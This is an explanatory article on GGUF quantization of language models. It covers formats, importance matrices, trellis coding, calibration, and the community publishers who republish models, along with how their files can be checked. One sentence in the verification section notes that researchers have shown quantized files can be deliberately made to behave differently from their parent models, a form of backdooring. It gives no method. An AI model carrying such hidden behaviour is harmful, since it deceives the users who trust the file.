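| Q4_K_S | 4.5 | 70.83% | 4.67 |
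| Q4_0 | 4.5 | 71.03% | 4.64 |

Even the plain Q4_0 preset mixes formats, because llama-quantize stores the output tensor in Q6_K. Q5_0 and Q5_K_S files are exactly the same size, although only Q5_K_S stores a minimum for each block.

These averages are for Llama 3.1 8B, and other models differ. The older guide lists Q4_K_M at 4.84 bits per weight for Llama 2 7B and 4.80 for Llama 2 70B. Llama 3.1 8B has a higher average mainly because the output tensor needs a row for each token in the vocabulary, and its vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, compared with 32,000 for Llama 2.

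Users can also override the rules. The `--pure` option gives every quantized tensor the same format, and other options set the format of particular tensors by name. Two publishers can therefore release different files of the same model under the same Q4_K_M label.

Mixing precisions adds especially little to the size of mixture-of-experts models, where the experts hold nearly all the weights. *Kimi K2.6 GGUF* describes a version of a very large model from the Chinese developer Moonshot that stores the experts in Q4_0 and everything else in Q8_0. This version averages 4.549 bits per weight, so only about 1% of the weights can be in Q8_0, and keeping them at 8 bits adds just 0.05 bits to the average.

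### What stays unquantized

llama-quantize leaves some tensors alone under every preset. It skips all tensors with only one dimension, such as the lists of numbers that rescale a layer's input. In mixture-of-experts models it also skips the routing tensors that choose the experts, where a small error could send a token to the wrong one. The other exceptions are mostly small tensors in less common architectures.

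These tensors add almost nothing to the file's size. In Llama 3.1 8B they contain about 266,000 weights, 0.003% of the total. llama.cpp stores them at 32 bits, so the guide lists even the "16-bit" file at 16.0005 bits per weight.

The token embeddings are a large table with one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. A Q4_K_M file of Llama 3.1 8B stores them in ordinary Q4_K, although Kurt names embeddings as an example of tensors that stay at higher precision. Some models use one table for both the embeddings and the output, and llama-quantize then stores it in the more precise output format.

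A tensor can also end up with more bits because of its shape. K-quants need rows that divide evenly into super-blocks of 256 weights. A row of 2,880 weights is not a multiple of 256, so llama-quantize replaces Q4_K with Q5_0, whose blocks of 32 do fit. Q5_K becomes Q5_1 and Q6_K becomes Q8_0. If blocks of 32 don't fit either, the tensor stays at 16 bits. A model with unusual dimensions can therefore have a noticeably larger file than its preset suggests.

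### Why activations are a separate matter

These formats store weights, which stay the same from one prompt to the next. Activations, the numbers the model computes while it runs, change with every token. A GGUF file contains no activations, and its label describes only the stored weights.

Qwen explains that llama.cpp expands the weights again for use in the computation. On many machines, though, the program doesn't write out a full 16-bit copy first. It temporarily rounds the activations to 8-bit integers with scales of their own and multiplies integers by integers. For a block in the symmetric form, the sum that the model needs is

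Σ (weight × activation) ≈ weight scale × activation scale × Σ (integer × integer)

The processor can do the sum in integer arithmetic and apply the two scales once at the end. An offset adds a second term, the offset times the sum of the block's activations. Q8_K, llama.cpp's temporary 8-bit format for use with K-quants, therefore stores the sum of each group of 16 integers in advance.

Rounding the activations to 8 bits adds a small further error, because 8-bit steps are much finer than 4-bit steps. The size of this error depends on the hardware and the build of llama.cpp, since some builds keep activations at 16 or 32 bits. The same Q4_K_M file can therefore give slightly different probabilities on two machines.

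## How files under 4 bits stay usable

Simple rounding breaks down quickly below 4 bits. Going from 4 bits to 2 leaves three steps across a block's range instead of 15, so the steps are five times as wide and the error variance is 25 times as large. *Broken on Arrival* (2026), a study of faulty public files, mentions a 2-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B, made without an importance matrix, that produced gibberish.

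Many 2-bit and 3-bit files still work because their makers choose scales according to how much each weight matters, store weights in groups, and give sensitive layers more bits. A developer can also train the model so that rounding its weights does less harm.

### The importance matrix

To make an importance matrix, llama-imatrix runs a sample text, called the calibration text, through the 16-bit model in chunks. For each input to a tensor, it averages the squared values over all the tokens. Recent versions of llama.cpp save these averages in a small, separate GGUF file.

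The squares come from the way a layer computes its outputs. Each output is a sum of weights times inputs, Σ wᵢxᵢ. If rounding changes weight i by eᵢ, the output changes by Σ eᵢxᵢ. Averaged over the text, the square of that change is

E[(Σ eᵢxᵢ)²] = Σ eᵢ² E[xᵢ²] + terms for pairs of different inputs

Dropping the pair terms leaves the quantity to minimize:

weighted error = Σ E[xᵢ²] × eᵢ²

vLLM's *iMatrix Importance-Weighted Quantization* gives the same formula with an adjustable exponent on the rounding error.

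Suppose two weights, 0.50 and 0.30, share a scale and get the integers 2 and 1. On the calibration text, the mean squared input is 1 for the first weight and 9 for the second.

| Scale | Restored weights | Errors | Plain squared error | Weighted squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.50 and 0.25 | 0 and −0.05 | 0.0025 | 9 × 0.0025 = 0.0225 |
| 0.30 | 0.60 and 0.30 | +0.10 and 0 | 0.0100 | 1 × 0.0100 = 0.0100 |

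Using the matrix changes the better scale from 0.25 to 0.30. Although 0.30 produces the larger rounding error, it is better because the model multiplies the second weight by inputs about three times as large. If the program could try every scale, it would choose about 0.285.

According to the community quantizer bartowski, llama.cpp uses the matrix to choose each block's scale. The matrix therefore improves a file without making it larger. Many users believe that the matrix determines how many bits each weight gets, a mistake bartowski admitted having spread.

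At 4 bits the improvement is modest. ikawrakow, who wrote this part of llama.cpp, reported that the matrix lowered the perplexity of a Q4_0 copy of the original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA from 6.12 to 6.03. It also fixed Q4_1 and Q5_1, which had done worse than Q4_0 and Q5_0 on some models despite using more bits. The gains are largest at the lowest bit widths. In *What text do you use to make the imatrix for your uploads?*, a publisher recommends a matrix for 5-bit files and smaller, and considers it very important below 4 bits.

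The method's main shortcut is to ignore the pair terms. If two inputs usually rise and fall together, rounding one weight up and the other down would cancel much of the error, but the matrix doesn't record which inputs do this. For a tensor with 4,096 inputs, it stores 4,096 averages, whereas a full table of pairs would have nearly 17 million entries. EAddario (2025), a llama.cpp contributor, considers the averages less accurate than covariances but still a reasonable proxy.

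A matrix can also lack data for parts of a model. *GSQ* (2026) warns that some experts in a mixture-of-experts model may get too little calibration data. In Mistral Large 4, for example, a text of 1.5 million tokens gives each expert about 47,000 on average, and rarely used ones may get far fewer. Where data are missing, llama.cpp fills in neutral values, which amounts to rounding without a matrix. Since July 2025 it has displayed a warning when this happens. *Qwen3.8 27B GGUF* notes that the model's prediction head, an extra part that guesses several tokens ahead to speed up generation, collects no calibration data.

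### I-quants and their tables of patterns

If each weight in a group of eight can take four values, the group has 4⁸ = 65,536 possible combinations. Most weights lie close to zero, so many of these combinations, such as those with all eight weights at the extremes, rarely occur. I-quants save space by taking all eight values at once from a fixed table of common combinations.

IQ2_XXS, for example, has a table of 256 patterns, each a list of eight magnitudes. The program finds the pattern closest to a group of weights, with the importance matrix setting how much each weight counts. It stores the pattern's number, the signs of the weights and a scale. A block of 32 weights takes up the following space:

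| Contents | Bits |
|---|---|
| 4 pattern numbers of 8 bits | 32 |
| 4 sets of signs of 7 bits | 28 |
| 1 scale of 4 bits | 4 |
| Total | 64 |

That makes 2 bits per weight, and a 16-bit number shared by 256 weights raises it to 2.06. Seven bits are enough for eight signs because the format allows only an even number of minus signs. When a group has an odd number of them, the program flips the sign that matters least. The next larger format, IQ2_XS, has 512 patterns and more scales. *2-bit quantizations (#4897)* lists it at 2.31 bits per weight.

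The patterns come from the E8 lattice, a regular arrangement of points in eight dimensions that packs equal spheres as densely as possible. Dense packing helps because it leaves few groups of weights far from the nearest pattern. *QuIP#* (Tseng, Chee and colleagues, 2024) introduced a 2-bit table based on this lattice. The table represents 65,536 patterns, but its symmetry means the program needs to store only 256 of them.

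QuIP# also rotates the weights before rounding them. It flips signs at random, then mixes the weights with a Hadamard transform, which uses only additions and subtractions plus a final scaling. The transform turns four weights of 1.60, 0, 0 and 0 into four weights of 0.80, so a single outlier no longer sets the scale for the others. When the model runs, the program applies a matching transform to the activations so that the results are still correct. Storing the signs adds less than 0.01 bits per weight.

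I-quants use the E8 lattice without the rotation. In a February change, ikawrakow (2024) describes forcing IQ2_XXS groups onto the lattice. In *What 2bit quantization approach are you using?*, he calls the overall method his own but concedes that AQLM, a competing method that learns its table from each model, has a slightly lower error at exactly 2 bits.

I-quants work noticeably worse without an importance matrix, according to the *GGUF quantization guide*. They also tend to run more slowly on ordinary processors, because the program looks up every group of weights in a table. The guide also counts IQ4_NL as an i-quant, although it works differently, giving each weight one of 16 values that are spaced more closely near zero.

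Very small models may not shrink below 4 bits per weight. Their rows often don't divide evenly into super-blocks of 256 weights, so llama-quantize substitutes larger formats. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) found that the "Q3_K_M" file of a 0.5-billion-parameter model contained no 3-bit tensors and averaged 5.66 bits per weight.

### Trellis coding

Larger groups make better use of the bits, but the table grows exponentially with group size. At 2 bits per weight, an unstructured table for groups of 16 would need more than four billion entries. Trellis coding gets the benefit of very large groups without such a table. *QTIP* (Tseng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) applied it to language models.

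A trellis file stores the weights as one long string of bits. To read a weight, the program looks at a window of the most recent bits and converts it into a number. It then slides the window along and reads the next weight. QTIP's authors illustrate this with windows of two bits that move one bit at a time, where 00 means 0.5, 01 means 0.1, 10 means 0.8 and 11 means 0.3. The string 0010110 then gives

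00, 01, 10, 01, 11, 10 → 0.5, 0.1, 0.8, 0.1, 0.3, 0.8

Each new weight adds only one bit but can take one of four values. However, neighboring windows overlap, so the window after 00 must be 00 or 01. In this example, the seven bits can be cut to six, because the last bit equals the first and the program can reuse the first.

The real version uses windows of 16 bits that move two bits at a time. This allows 65,536 possible windows while storing only 2 bits per weight. The program computes each window's value with a few arithmetic instructions, so it doesn't need a large table. The windows also overlap predictably, so a GPU can decode many weights at once.

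Finding the best string is harder because a sequence of 256 weights has 2⁵¹² possible strings, too many to try. The encoder uses the Viterbi algorithm, which goes through the weights one by one and keeps only the best string ending in each possible window. It can drop any worse string with the same ending because both could continue in the same ways. The work therefore grows in proportion to the number of weights.

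For random numbers from a bell curve with a variance of 1, Tseng, Sun and colleagues give these errors at 2 bits:

| Method | Weights coded together | Mean squared error | Excess over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method for single weights | 1 | 0.118 | 87% |
| QuIP#'s lattice table | 8 | 0.089 | 41% |
| QTIP's trellis | 256 | 0.069 | 10% |
| Theoretical limit | Unlimited | 0.063 | 0% |

Since one extra bit cuts the error to about a quarter, using the trellis instead of rounding each weight separately reduces error about as much as adding 0.4 bits per weight. A better code would add little more. These figures depend on the rotation giving the weights a bell-curve distribution, and *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) cautions that this is a design assumption, not a theorem about real weights.

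Trellis files are also harder to make and run. When ikawrakow (2024) tried the idea, quantizing Llama 3.1 8B took between 2.5 and 4.5 minutes on a 32-core processor. The trial version could run the resulting files only on NVIDIA GPUs, because ikawrakow expected them to be slow on ordinary processors and Macs. EXL3, the format for NVIDIA GPUs, uses a trellis. *Computed Permutation Trellis Coding* (2026) has since presented a GPU encoder 2,400 times as fast as QTIP's at equal quality. A simpler trellis accounts for a factor of 32, and better programming accounts for the remaining factor of 75.

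### NariQ's 2-bit and 3-bit files

*NariQ* (Kim, 2026) combined a trellis with calibration for agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks by calling tools. Its versions of Qwen3.8-27B at 3.0, 2.5 and 2.0 bits per weight take up 10.1, 8.4 and 6.8 GB. The original takes up 55.6 GB, but that includes a vision part and a prediction head that the smaller figures leave out.

Kim recorded the 16-bit model as it worked on programming tasks. These recordings contain long stretches of program output and file contents, which the model has to read but never write. NariQ therefore measures the quantized model's error only at the tokens the 16-bit model wrote, and keeps the rest of the recording as context.

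On DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks, the 16-bit model solved 44, the 3.0-bit file 47, the 2.5-bit file 46 and the 2.0-bit file 33. The 3.0-bit and 2.5-bit files appear lossless, but each version had only one attempt per task. On the fraction of new tests passed, the 3.0-bit file scored 1.9 points higher than the 16-bit model, with a standard error of 3.2, so the data are still compatible with a true loss of about four points. Kim also tested only one model.

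The development record suggests that the new weight format accounted for much of the improvement, though Kim argues that a better format alone would not have been enough. Switching to the trellis cut the KL divergence on agent tasks, a measure of how much the copy's predictions differ from the original's, by a factor of 3.2. All the later changes together cut it by a further factor of 2.7.

The NariQ files are in GGUF format, but standard llama.cpp can't run them. They need Kim's modified version, which is tuned for one generation of NVIDIA GPUs and falls back to the CPU on cards older than the 2020 Ampere generation.

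### Giving some layers more bits

In January 2025 Unsloth released a "1.58-bit" version of DeepSeek-R1, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion weights. The file took 131 GB, about 1.56 bits per weight. Unsloth stored most of the expert weights at around 1.5 bits and kept attention and other sensitive parts at 4 bits or more.

An example shows why uneven allocation helps. Suppose two parts of a model are the same size, and storing both at 3 bits causes a loss of 1 in the first and 10 in the second, for a total of 11. Removing a bit multiplies a part's loss by about 3.9, and adding a bit divides it by about the same number. With 2 bits for the first part and 4 for the second, the losses become 3.9 and 2.6, so the total falls to 6.5 while the file stays the same size.

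Experts are good candidates for the lowest bit widths mainly because they hold nearly all the weights, so using more bits for the rest of the model adds little to the file size. This would make sense even if expert weights were as sensitive to quantization as the others.

Expert weights are probably also less sensitive to rounding. An error in one expert affects only the tokens sent to it, while an error in an attention layer affects every token and can carry over to later ones through the KV cache. Every token still passes through some coarsely rounded experts, but the model adds their outputs together, so their errors can partly cancel. These reasons are plausible but not measured, and the argument from size is firmer.

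Uniform rounding seems to fail on such models. When Unsloth tested DeepSeek-V3.1, standard 1-bit files made without selective layer quantization either failed to load or produced nonsense and endless loops, as did other publishers' 1-bit and 2-bit files. Unsloth was testing its competitors' work, though, so some of these failures might have been avoidable.

Unsloth says its early method was effective only for mixture-of-experts models. Its successor, Dynamic 2.0, chooses a format for every layer of every model and also covers dense models, where its benefit is less obvious. For Gemma 3 27B, Unsloth's figures show that Dynamic 2.0 lowered the KL divergence of a 2-bit file from 0.230 to 0.221, while the file grew from 9.78 to 9.95 GB. Unsloth describes the drop in divergence as around 7.5%, but its figures show a drop of 3.8%. Interpolating between the older 2-bit and 3-bit files suggests that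 the extra 0.17 GB alone should have reduced the divergence by about 6%. The same check gives a similar result for most of the other sizes.

Unsloth followed with Dynamic 3.0 in August 2026, which used a new calibration text and a revised choice of layers. Unsloth advertises large gains for it but gives few details of how it selects layers. In November, Unsloth (2026) released version 3.1 for Qwen3.8-27B and two other models. Unsloth still warns against using 1-bit files for agents, because the models then loop, return empty answers or fail to call tools.

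Other developers have automated the choice. A llama.cpp proposal by EAddario (2025) measures the error of each tensor in every available format and then searches for the mixture with the lowest total error at a given file size. NariQ solves the same kind of problem:

minimize Σ loss(m, kₘ), subject to Σ nₘkₘ ≤ bit budget

Here m is a part of the model, nₘ is its number of weights, and kₘ is the number of bits per weight. Kim estimates each part's loss at one bit width, then predicts the part's loss at the other widths from the known error of the trellis code.

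The prediction failed at 1 bit. In the 2.0-bit file, the search had assigned 1 bit to 12 parts. Raising them to 2 bits added only 0.021 bits per weight to the average and reduced the KL divergence by 7.2%, far more than the estimate had suggested for that increase in size. Kim therefore set a minimum of 2 bits for all these layers.

NariQ even uses different numbers of bits within a single tensor. Qwen3.8's output tensor has a row for each of 248,320 tokens, but only about 13% of those tokens appeared in what the model wrote during calibration. Kim sorted the rows into 16 bands by how likely the model was to predict each token, and gave likelier tokens more bits. Rare tokens still got at least 2 bits, because 1-bit bands had hurt text that uses rare tokens, such as text in other languages.

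### The dispute over calibration text

For calibration text, some publishers use Wikipedia articles, some use mixtures of code and prose, and some have tried random tokens. In an early exchange, *What settings are you using for this iMatrix quant?*, cosmojg suggested near-random text to a publisher who always used Wikipedia.

Unsloth objects to calibrating on Wikipedia because testers often measure perplexity and KL divergence on Wikipedia articles. A file calibrated on similar text can then score well without being better at anything else. Unsloth also argues that plain text without a chat template is a poor match for chat models.

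*When Calibration Data Matter in Sub-4-Bit Language Model Quantization* (Jiang, Chen and Tian, 2026) tested six models on ten benchmarks, comparing calibration on general text with calibration on a mixture that included training questions from some of those benchmarks. At 4 bits, the mixture changed average accuracy by less than 0.1 points with each method. At 2 bits, it raised accuracy by 1.8 points with two methods that repeatedly adjust their rounding to fit the calibration text.

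With the stronger of those methods, scores across five of the models rose by 3.9 points on three tests that the calibration text targeted and by 0.2 on five unrelated ones. When the calibration questions had wrong answers marked as correct, about 90% of the average gain remained, so the models were not simply learning the answers. The calibration seems to have protected whatever parts of the model such questions use.

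The result most relevant to llama.cpp users is probably for a simpler method that only searches for importance-weighted scales, much as llama.cpp does with an importance matrix. Changing the calibration text made almost no difference to this method at 2, 3 or 4 bits. The 2-bit result is weak evidence because those copies were already badly damaged, but the 3-bit copies still worked fairly well. This suggests that an ordinary importance matrix can overfit only to a limited degree, although the experiment did not include i-quants.

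Other results show that the choice of calibration text can affect a copy's scores. In *Preserving LLM Capabilities through Calibration Data Curation* (2025), 4-bit AWQ copies of Llama 3 8B scored 65.3 on commonsense questions when calibrated on Wikipedia text and 67.4 when calibrated on the best alternative. Wikipedia text also gave the lowest scores in math and code. *GSQ* found that the calibration text made a material difference to 2-bit copies of a mixture-of-experts model.

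More calibration text doesn't always help. *FluxBin* (2026) reports overfitting above 512 samples with its 2-bit method. *All for 1-Bit* (2026) found stable results from 32 to 512 samples, with the best at around 256, but it tested only perplexity and drew all its text from one source.

The clearest case of overfitting comes from Kim. An early 2.0-bit NariQ file, with scales tuned only on coding sessions, scored 77.3% on AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 97.7% for the original. Adding general material to the tuning data raised the score to 86.0%. NariQ adjusts its scales by training, so it can fit the tuning text more closely than an importance matrix can.

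Dynamic 3.0 raises the same suspicion, since Unsloth refined its calibration text for coding agents and chat. Unsloth says it uses this text only to collect importance statistics, not to train the model. It also says that it removed overlaps between calibration and test material, and that its small files improved on unseen Wikipedia text and code. The larger files improved much less, so Unsloth kept the older method for them. Unsloth published the importance matrix, so anyone can check it.

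This reply answers the criticism that the files are fitted to particular test passages, but it is less convincing against the criticism that they favor certain kinds of work. Unsloth's main new test uses 300 prompts that were not in the calibration text, but many of them come from coding-agent benchmarks, the kind of task the calibration text was meant to cover. The test on unseen Wikipedia text is more informative for someone who wants a model to write fiction in Polish, though it is still only a rough guide.

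### Training a model for low precision

Quantization-aware training adjusts a model's weights before they are permanently rounded. The training program keeps a precise version of every weight but runs the model with rounded ones. It measures the rounded model's mistakes and uses them to adjust the precise weights. A tiny change in a weight usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the calculated adjustment would usually be zero. To avoid this, the program ignores the rounding step when it calculates the adjustments. Over many repetitions, training adjusts the weights to compensate for one another's rounding errors.

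Training a model for a quantized format takes training text, a chosen target format and far more computing power than ordinary quantization, so usually only the model's developers do it. Google released versions of Gemma 3 trained for Q4_0, a 4-bit format. Unsloth tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. The 12-billion-parameter model scored 67.07% at 4 bits and 67.15% at 16 bits. The 27-billion-parameter model scored 70.64% at 4 bits and 71.5% at 16 bits.

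Unsloth's own 4-bit file of the larger model, made by ordinary quantization without such training, did about as well, scoring 71.47%. It is about 0.4 GB smaller than Google's file when both are measured in the same units. Unsloth advertises a difference of 2 GB, but it lists Google's file at both 17.2 and 16.05 GB, apparently because it mixed decimal and binary units.

The training also appears to help only with the format it targets. When Unsloth converted Google's specially trained weights to 14 other formats, they scored lower than the ordinary weights in 13 of them. In IQ2_XXS, for example, they scored 56.57%, compared with 59.20% for the ordinary weights.

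Some models go below 2 bits per weight. Prism ML's *Ternary Bonsai 27B*, the predecessor of Ternary Bonsai 2.5, is a version of Qwen3.6-27B in which every weight is −1, 0 or 1 times a scale shared by 128 weights. Three possible values take log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits, and the 16-bit scale adds 0.125 bits per weight, which gives the advertised 1.71. However, the file stores each weight in a 2-bit slot, so it takes 7.17 GB, or about 2.1 bits per weight, instead of the 5.8 GB that 1.71 bits would take. Prism ML's *Ternary Bonsai 27B Mlx 2bit* criticizes a popular "2-bit" version of the same model for really using 2.8 bits, but its own label also understates the bits used, by a smaller amount.

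Prism ML's *Bonsai 27B Gguf* reports that the ternary model retains 95% of the 16-bit original's quality. This average can hide large losses in particular areas. One Hugging Face user has reported that the model is severely degraded in Russian and slips into English.

### When the original has only 4 bits

OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025 with the expert weights already in MXFP4. In this format, each weight is a 4-bit number whose possible values are unevenly spaced, and each group of 32 weights shares an 8-bit scale, for a total of 4.25 bits per weight. Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking that November with its experts in INT4, which uses evenly spaced 4-bit integers. Both developers had introduced the low precision in the later stages of training.

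For such a model, "loss from quantization" means loss relative to the published 4-bit weights, because no 16-bit version of the final model is available. Expanding those weights to 16 bits only stores the same few values in a larger file. A 4-bit copy can be identical to the original, and an 8-bit copy is larger but no better. If low precision reduced the model's abilities, the developer's published scores already reflect that loss, and outsiders cannot measure it.

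Compression saves less space when the original model already uses fewer bits per weight. Unsloth's 1-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B is 89% smaller than the original, but its 1-bit version of the newer Kimi-K3 is 62% smaller. If both copies use about 1.8 bits per weight, Kimi-K3's original must average between 4 and 5 bits per weight.

Even a conversion from one 4-bit format to another can add errors. For example, an INT4 block with a scale of 0.08 and a largest integer of 7 has a largest weight of 0.56. The usual Q4_0 routine divides that weight by −8 to get a new scale of −0.07. A weight of 0.24, stored as 3 in the original block, is then stored as −3 and decodes to 0.21. A converter that keeps the original scale avoids this error.

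llama.cpp can store MXFP4 weights directly, and support for other low-precision originals is improving. According to Local Model Watch's *ggml v1.2.0リリース* (2026), the December 4 release of the ggml library added support for the separate scales that accompany FP8, a common 8-bit format, and NVFP4, NVIDIA's 4-bit format. With those scales available, the software can use the developer's rounded values as they are and doesn't have to round them again.

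## Who republishes every major release

Most people who run a quantized model download it from a community quantizer rather than converting it themselves. Community quantizers are people or groups who convert other people's models and publish the results, usually on Hugging Face. A handful of them cover nearly every notable release, and they often publish files on the day a model comes out.

### TheBloke

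Tom Jobbins, who publishes as TheBloke, dominated this work in 2023. That September, *theBloke's Impact* (maddes8cht, 2023) called TheBloke "the unofficial go-to resource" for quantized models. It described TheBloke as fast, reliable, good at documenting the files, and the only publisher with a complete set of variants for every available model. Many models came in three formats (GPTQ, AWQ and GGUF), so people with different hardware could use them. TheBloke's model pages credited a grant from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

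As of June 2026, the newest repositories on TheBloke's Hugging Face profile dated from January 31, 2024, and held three versions of a small chat model called CapybaraHermes. The GGUF version still had about 1,140 downloads in a month, more than two years after its release.

### The accounts that took over

Several accounts now share the work that TheBloke did.

| Account | Who runs it | What it mostly publishes |
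|---|---|---|
| bartowski | One person, with a job at the model developer Arcee AI | More than 20 GGUF versions of each notable new model |
| Unsloth | A company that makes software for training and running models | GGUF files with its own mixtures of precisions, and some formats for GPU servers |
| lmstudio-community | The company behind the desktop program LM Studio | A few GGUF versions of selected models |
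| ggml-org | llama.cpp's developers | A few GGUF versions of selected models |
| mradermacher | A pseudonymous publisher | GGUF versions of fine-tuned models, including obscure ones |
| TensorBlock | A company with three listed team members | GGUF versions of thousands of lesser-known models |
| mlx-community | Volunteers who use Apple's MLX software | MLX versions for Macs |

bartowski comes closest to TheBloke's old role. In November 2025 bartowski's profile listed two positions, research engineer at Arcee AI and official model curator for LM Studio, and 8,204 followers. bartowski also asks for donations on the model pages.

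Some of bartowski's work appears under LM Studio's name because of the curating job. LM Studio's *Qwen3 8B GGUF* credits bartowski with the quantization. In November 2024 the two accounts' repositories for QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Qwen, appeared in the same second, so a single script probably created both. Someone who switches from one account's faulty file to the other's may therefore get the same fault.

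Nobody in the table charges for the files, but the companies benefit because the files attract users to their software. LM Studio's program is useless without models, and Unsloth's model pages promote its desktop program. A week after Qwen3.8 came out, Unsloth's *Qwen3.8* collection had five repositories. Two held GGUF files, one for each size of the model, and two held 8-bit and 4-bit versions of the smaller model for GPU servers. The fifth held an unquantized copy of the smaller model.

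TensorBlock publishes many more models, with 4,947 listed on its page in July 2026, but most attract little interest. Thirty neighboring entries on that list, including models for Bulgarian, Polish, Korean and Cantonese, each had fewer than 100 downloads. All thirty were updated on January 27, which suggests that a script updated the collection.

mradermacher also covers models that the better-known accounts tend to skip. In November 2024, for example, the account released 11 versions of an altered QwQ-32B-Preview from which another user had removed the refusals. At the other extreme, ggml-org's *Qwen3-32B-GGUF* offers only 4-bit, 8-bit and 16-bit versions.

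### Qwen3.8-27B from release to replacement

Some publishers began preparing conversions of Qwen3.8-27B before its weights were available. In *qwen38 27b*, huginnfork listed repositories for 8-bit and 4-bit versions as "reserved ahead of the upstream release" and planned to fill them as soon as Qwen published the weights, which Qwen did on August 14, 2026.

About two hours into *Qwen 3.8 27B*, a Hacker News discussion that erdaltoprak started, a user was already complaining about the chat template and recommending a repaired one. By about the fifth hour, Willison had run LM Studio's 17 GB GGUF file on a laptop, where it took 21 minutes to draw a pelican on a bicycle.

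Unsloth, LM Studio and ggml-org all had GGUF files online that day. So did AtomicChat, which makes another desktop program for local models. Its founder announced 16 versions, from 8.5 to 28.9 GB, on Qwen's page for the model. AtomicChat had also tested those 16 and 20 files from the other three publishers on one machine.

bartowski's repository was up by August 15, when users posted the first problem reports on *Qwen3.8 27B GGUF*, its Hugging Face page. It holds 27 versions, which brings the total for these five publishers to at least 63.

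Unsloth's first files were an early preview of its Dynamic 3.0 method. Unsloth released the finished version about five days later, and by then it had counted 5.1 million downloads of its Qwen3.8 files. Many people presumably still have a preview file.

A change history kept by the security company Palo Alto Networks shows that Unsloth also deleted ten published files from the repository and renamed others within about a week of the release. The deleted files included the plain Q4_K_M version, a type that many guides recommend by default. Soon after Unsloth released version 3.1 in November, a user pointed out on the *Qwen3.8 27B GGUF* page that one file was still the old version.

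### Automation, computing power and storage

Quantizers can work this fast because scripts do nearly everything and can run every step from downloading the checkpoint to uploading the finished files with a standard model page. TheBloke's upload messages, listed by the security company Protect AI, follow a fixed pattern that includes the exact llama.cpp version. bartowski's *Qwen3.8 27B GGUF* page includes the settings for a program called auto_quant_v2, which puts the calibration text into the model's own chat format.

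In November 2024, bartowski's repository for QwQ-32B-Preview, a 32-billion-parameter model, went from creation to 27 versions in 100 minutes. LM Studio's repository for the same model, with four versions, was complete in about 20 minutes.

The rounding itself takes little computing power. At the speed of Kurt's server, rounding a 27-billion-parameter model would take about two and a half minutes per version, or about an hour for 26 versions. I-quants take longer.

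Calibration needs more powerful hardware because the 16-bit model must process the whole calibration text. bartowski's text for Qwen3.8-27B has 583 chunks of 512 tokens, or about 300,000 tokens. AtomicChat used almost five million tokens, according to its *Qwen3.8 27B GGUF* page. It divided them among seven workers and merged the results. The merged matrix is the same as one from a single long run because the program only adds up squared inputs.

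Testing adds more work. AtomicChat used four RTX 5090 graphics cards to run the 16-bit model as a reference, and the model's saved predictions took up 88 GB. It also built and measured ten versions of one 4-bit file to choose how to distribute the bits. A publisher can avoid most of this work by using the standard presets and skipping the testing, which helps explain how a three-person company can list nearly 5,000 models.

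bartowski's 27 versions of Qwen3.8-27B take up 478 GB, nearly nine times as much as the 16-bit file. Uploading them over a one-gigabit connection would take a little over an hour, about as long as quantizing the model. If TensorBlock's repositories average 50 GB, roughly the size of a dozen versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, its collection takes up about 250 terabytes.

Hugging Face hosts all these files. TheBloke and bartowski both have its paid PRO plan. Hugging Face limits the size of each file, so AtomicChat had to publish its 88 GB of reference predictions in parts. bartowski likewise splits the 16-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B, the only one of the 27 versions larger than 30 GB.

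Scripts can also fail unnoticed. In *Q3_K_XL?*, a discussion of Unsloth's Qwen3.5-27B files, a user who had been waiting hours for a version to appear was told that the script seemed to have stopped at random and that Unsloth was looking into it.

People who don't want to write a script can use GGUF-my-repo, a web tool on Hugging Face. The user enters a model's name and chooses a preset, and the tool converts the model and uploads the result to the user's account. This lets almost anyone publish a conversion, including people who would not recognize a broken one. Gerganov, llama.cpp's creator, also appears to have used the tool, since ggml-org's *Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507-Q8_0-GGUF*, which he uploaded, has its tag.

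### Does the file match its parent?

A GGUF file contains no proof of which model it came from, and a repository's name doesn't prove it either. Qwen instructs llama.cpp users to look on Hugging Face for models with names ending in "GGUF", and Mac users to look for names ending in "MLX", but anyone can give a repository such a name.

Many publishers offer little evidence for their descriptions of their files. An uploader called Chungulus describes one *Qwen3.8 27B GGUF* repository as a "vanilla quantization" and not a fine-tune or a merge. This may well be true, but a reader can't verify it from the statement alone. Even a detailed description isn't proof, because people can copy it. Two days after the release, another account's *Qwen3.8 27B GGUF* page had Unsloth's text, including the claim that the file used Unsloth's new method. The files may have been genuine copies of Unsloth's, but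 a reader could not tell from the page.

Some publishers give enough detail for others to check their work. FriendliAI's *Qwen3.8 27B AWQ* lists the exact revision of Qwen's checkpoint, the software versions, the number and kind of calibration samples, and the hardware. bartowski names the llama.cpp release and publishes both the calibration text and the importance matrix. A user could download the original, repeat the conversion and compare the two files. Checking a copy this way takes more work than making one's own, so it is mainly useful to researchers and to companies that need an audit.

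A quicker check can still find mistakes. One reader examined AtomicChat's 16 files by downloading only the list of tensors at the start of each, 192 MiB in all. AtomicChat had written that every file stored the model's prediction head in Q5_K, but the reader found that eight did not. One of the eight, the version AtomicChat recommended for 16 GB graphics cards, stored part of the head in a 3-bit format without calibration data.

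AtomicChat's quality tests could not have caught this error, because the head doesn't run during them. The reader could spot it only because AtomicChat had described its files in such detail, and errors are harder to find when publishers describe less. The list gives each tensor's format and shape, but the reader can't tell from it whether the numbers inside came from Qwen.

Most mismatches are probably accidents, but researchers have shown that someone can deliberately make a quantized file behave differently from its parent. Security scans offer only partial protection. Protect AI's list marks many of TheBloke's uploads as "never scanned", and its scanner looks only for known threats and doesn't compare the weights with the original.

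### Is the chat template intact?

A repaired template can be better than an exact copy of the developer's. Several people in the Hacker News discussion complained that developers, including Google, often release models with faulty templates, which Unsloth or volunteers then fix. One commenter expected about two weeks of small fixes after any new architecture is released.

Unsloth advertises this work as a main advantage of its files. It has worked on fixes with model teams at Qwen, Meta, Mistral, Google and Microsoft. For Qwen3.8, it advertises more reliable tool calls and support for an extra message type that some coding agents use.

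Users benefit from these repairs, but they have to trust the publisher's judgment as well as its copying.

### Will anyone replace a faulty file?

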